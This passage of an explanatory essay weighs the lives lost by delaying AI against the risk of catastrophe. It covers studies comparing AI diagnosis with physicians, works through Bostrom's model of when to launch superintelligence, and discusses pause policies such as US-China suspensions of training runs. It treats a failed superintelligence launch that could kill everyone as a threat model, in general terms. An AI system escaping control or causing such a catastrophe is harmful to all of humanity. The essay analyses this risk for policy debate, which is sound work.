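The argument against delaying robotaxis subtracts the deaths they cause from the lives they save, but Andreessen doesn't subtract any deaths that AI might cause. He lists "existential risk", the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, as one of the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives AI might end, and also whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. The second question is a good one, because a government could restrict the largest general-purpose models without restricting programs that read X-rays. Slowing AI in this way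 would lead to deaths only if the restricted models would have saved lives.

The charge of murder goes too far even for someone who thinks letting people die is as bad as killing them. Murder normally requires an intention to do serious harm, and an official who delays an AI system for fear of an accident is trying to prevent harm. The charge would also apply to many other people, such as an investor who slightly delays a life-saving technology by funding a video game instead of a cancer laboratory.

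### Medical diagnosis

Medicine is the closest parallel to driving, because researchers can compare an AI system with doctors on the same patients. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by simulating a panel of doctors, and announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time. Physicians were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

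*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the real patient never had, it invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis from one to five, and four or more counts as correct. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

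In that earlier version, physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that these are core resources of modern medicine, and that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. The 2026 study addressed part of the objection by allowing references. This raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind. But they worked alone, and a hospital would normally send cases this hard to specialists.

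Neither version measured deaths. A better diagnosis saves a life only if doctors can treat the disease and would otherwise have found it too late. On the emergency cases, the system would make 330 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Suppose that one in 20 of the errors it prevents would be fatal if nobody corrected it, and that doctors would correct nine in ten of them in time without the system. The system would then save between one and two lives per 1,000 patients (330 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.65). If doctors would correct only half, it would save about eight, and a hospital can't determine from a simulation which figure is closer to the truth.

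It also can't measure the harm from unnecessary tests, such as bleeding after a biopsy, because the tests are simulated. Every case in the journal ended in a diagnosis its editors thought worth publishing, so the cases provide little evidence of how often the system would raise a false alarm about a healthy person.

Another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used real emergency cases. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the information available at three moments between a patient's arrival and admission, according to WRVO (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases and physicians in 55 per cent. That 12-point lead is much smaller than the 33-point lead on Microsoft's emergency cases, though the models and methods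 differed. The hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect them.

Microsoft and Beth Israel plan to try MAI-DxO on patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). So far, the evidence for MAI-DxO is more like Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler than Waymo's record on the road. If hospital trials found that such a system reduced deaths, withholding it would lead to deaths in the same sense as withholding a safer car. That would be a strong reason to use it in hospitals, but not much of a reason to hurry towards an AI that outperforms people at everything.

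### Bostrom's case for superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, describes him as an academic who introduced many people to the idea of superintelligence and to its risks. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) includes the risk that Andreessen leaves out, and concludes that people alive today should accept a great deal of that risk.

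He starts from the premise that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will eventually die without some radical advance in medicine. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

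The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It assumes that:

- people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence;
- if the launch succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and so lives another 1,400 years on average;
- if the launch fails, everyone dies at once;
- only people who already exist count.

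If *x* is the chance of failure, launching gives people more years on average when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent (1 − 40 ÷ 60), which is still enormous by the standards of any other technology.

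Few people propose never building it. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book calls for a global ban on advanced AI, seem to Bostrom to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. He therefore also models how long to wait if research makes the launch safer each year. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the chance of failure has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

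*m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his death rates imply that people should launch once it reaches about 19 per cent. They should therefore wait eight months if the risk is 20 per cent today, and a little over nine years if it is 50 per cent.

These waits are too short, because in the model people die too soon. The model's *m*₀ is 2.5 per cent a year, the constant death rate that gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. At that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year. The actual number is 62 million a year (170,000 a day), or 0.76 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive, since most of them are young enough to have decades left. With the actual rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 6 per cent, or 7 per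 cent once today's population has aged a little. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is then about ten years instead of eight months.

Bostrom argues that valuing distant years less than near ones usually favours a later launch, as does being reluctant to gamble one's current life on a much longer one. Expecting life to be better after the launch favours an earlier date. He also argues that safety research would go fastest just after engineers had built a superintelligent system, because they could test the system itself. He advises building the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before putting it into wide use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a web forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

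### What a year's delay would have to achieve

For a much simpler estimate, suppose that a year's delay costs 6 million lives, about a tenth of the world's annual deaths, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. Counting only these deaths, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion, which is about 0.07 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 1,400.

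Each assumption moves the answer:

| Assumption | Fall in the chance of catastrophe needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delay costs 6 million lives | 0.07 |
| Delay costs 600,000 lives | 0.007 |
| Delay costs 62 million lives, every death in a year | 0.76 |
| The catastrophe would kill half of humanity | 0.15 |
| Years of life count instead of lives; the people lost to delay had 10 years left, others 40 | 0.02 |
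| 100 billion future people count as much as the living | 0.006 |
| A year's delay adds 0.1 points to the risk of extinction from other causes | 0.17 |
| The last two together | 0.11 |

The 1,400-year lifespans hardly matter here because they raise the value of each life lost to delay and each life lost in a catastrophe by about the same amount.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much value is given to future people. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if they count, even a very long delay can be right so long as it lowers existential risk. His 2026 paper leaves them out and defers that analysis to later work, so the two conclusions don't contradict each other, but a reader who cares about future generations can't rely on the new one. Counting future people doesn't always favour waiting, because they would also lose everything if a war or an engineered pandemic wiped out humanity during the delay.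 This is why the value in the last row of the table is so much higher than in the sixth. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighed the risk of launching against such background risks and was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity".

A pause could also raise the chance of catastrophe, which makes the threshold of 0.07 percentage points harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a one-year pause will either lower that chance by one percentage point or raise it by one. If the delay also means that 6 million lives are not saved, the pause is worthwhile only if it is more than about 54 per cent likely to lower the risk. Nobody can estimate the effects of a pause that precisely.

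### How cars and superintelligence differ

| | Self-driving cars | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the risk | Crash records from hundreds of millions of miles | Arguments, models and tests of weaker systems |
| Largest loss | Limited by the size of the fleet | Possibly everyone |
| Reversibility | Regulators can take the cars off the road within days | Perhaps none after a failed launch |
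| Failures | Some faults affect a whole fleet, but most crashes are separate events | One failure could affect the whole world |
| Who bears the risk | People on the roads where the cars drive | Everyone, including people whose governments had no say |

A robotaxi company can learn from its mistakes because the losses are limited and it can reverse course. Uber did so after the Tempe crash, and RAND's case for early release assumes this kind of learning. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker AI systems in the same way, but they could not learn from a failure that killed everyone.

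Averages are also more meaningful when failures happen separately. A country that accepts ten deaths a year to prevent a hundred will see something close to that result every year. At a 96 per cent risk of failure, Bostrom's simplest model gives people an average of 56 more years of life (0.04 × 1,400), compared with the 40 they could otherwise expect. But nobody would get 56 years, because everyone would either die at once, which is the more likely outcome, or live for centuries. A patient can reasonably take such a gamble with her own life, so Bostrom's surgery analogy works well for her. It works less well for a government, which would be taking the gamble for everyone, including people who had refused.

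The risk isn't shared equally either. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If the risk of failure is 19 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers the chance of living to see a successful launch from 81 to 78 per cent for someone with a 6 per cent chance of dying in that time, roughly an 80-year-old. For a healthy 20-year-old, waiting raises the chance from 81 to 83 per cent.

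A consequentialist would wait, because at today's death rate about 100 million more people would live through a successful launch. An ex ante contractualist, who compares one person's prospects with another's, would launch now, because the older woman loses more by waiting than the younger man gains. On that view, people who might be born later have no complaint, because they never exist if everyone dies, which is the reasoning behind Parfit's non-identity problem.

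### Speculative harms and speculative benefits

The danger from superintelligence is speculative, as opponents of a pause often say, in the sense that nobody has observed it. An AI that cures ageing is speculative in the same sense. Crash records give a fair idea of how many statistical victims a safer car would save, but the people Andreessen says regulators are murdering are conjectural, because their number depends on what an AI that doesn't exist would have been able to do.

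The possibility that superintelligence is a long way off doesn't help either side. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that it would arrive soon enough for a year's delay to matter. The expected number of lives lost through delay falls to a tenth, but so does the reduction in risk that the delay could bring, so the comparison comes out the same. People who dismiss the danger because superintelligence is far-fetched and people who want a pause because it may be near must both apply the same odds to its benefits, including the possible cures and the 1,400-year lives.

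Whether an AI could design better drugs and whether people could control it are separate questions, and the evidence may be better for one than for the other. Better diagnosis and other more modest benefits of AI don't depend on superintelligence, and they are the least speculative part of Andreessen's case.

Medical progress of this kind could even strengthen the case for waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a much safer launch would then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now. He doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would cut deaths so quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would presumably need testing too, but in his basic model,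 death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives.

### Speed or a pause

A better argument for speed than the accusation of murder is that a badly run pause could increase the danger. Bostrom lists 14 ways this might happen. Work could move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while the most powerful systems were on hold, so that AI advanced in one dangerous leap when the pause ended. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban. Banning robotaxis raises few of these problems, since a ban in Boston doesn't make the cars in Phoenix more dangerous.

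In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom responds to Bostrom's paper and another by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He calls their position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from developing AI quickly than most people, who are younger. But he thinks the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65.

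Supporters of a pause can also use Bostrom's own advice to stop before putting a finished system into wide use. Even if superintelligence could have prevented every death in the world, a six-month pause at that point would lose about 31 million lives. On a simple count of lives, the pause would be worth it if it lowered the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. If six months of testing cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9, the pause would save, in expectation, more than twice as many lives as it lost.

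But a pause requires someone who is able to stop. Bostrom prefers that the leading company use its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He also says that it is unclear who leads and that any lead is a matter of months. A company three months ahead can't safely pause for a year unless its rivals pause too. For that situation, he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle. The fixed period would reduce the danger of a permanent ban. Governments would have to negotiate the terms and inspections before the systems were ready, so faster development would leave them less time.
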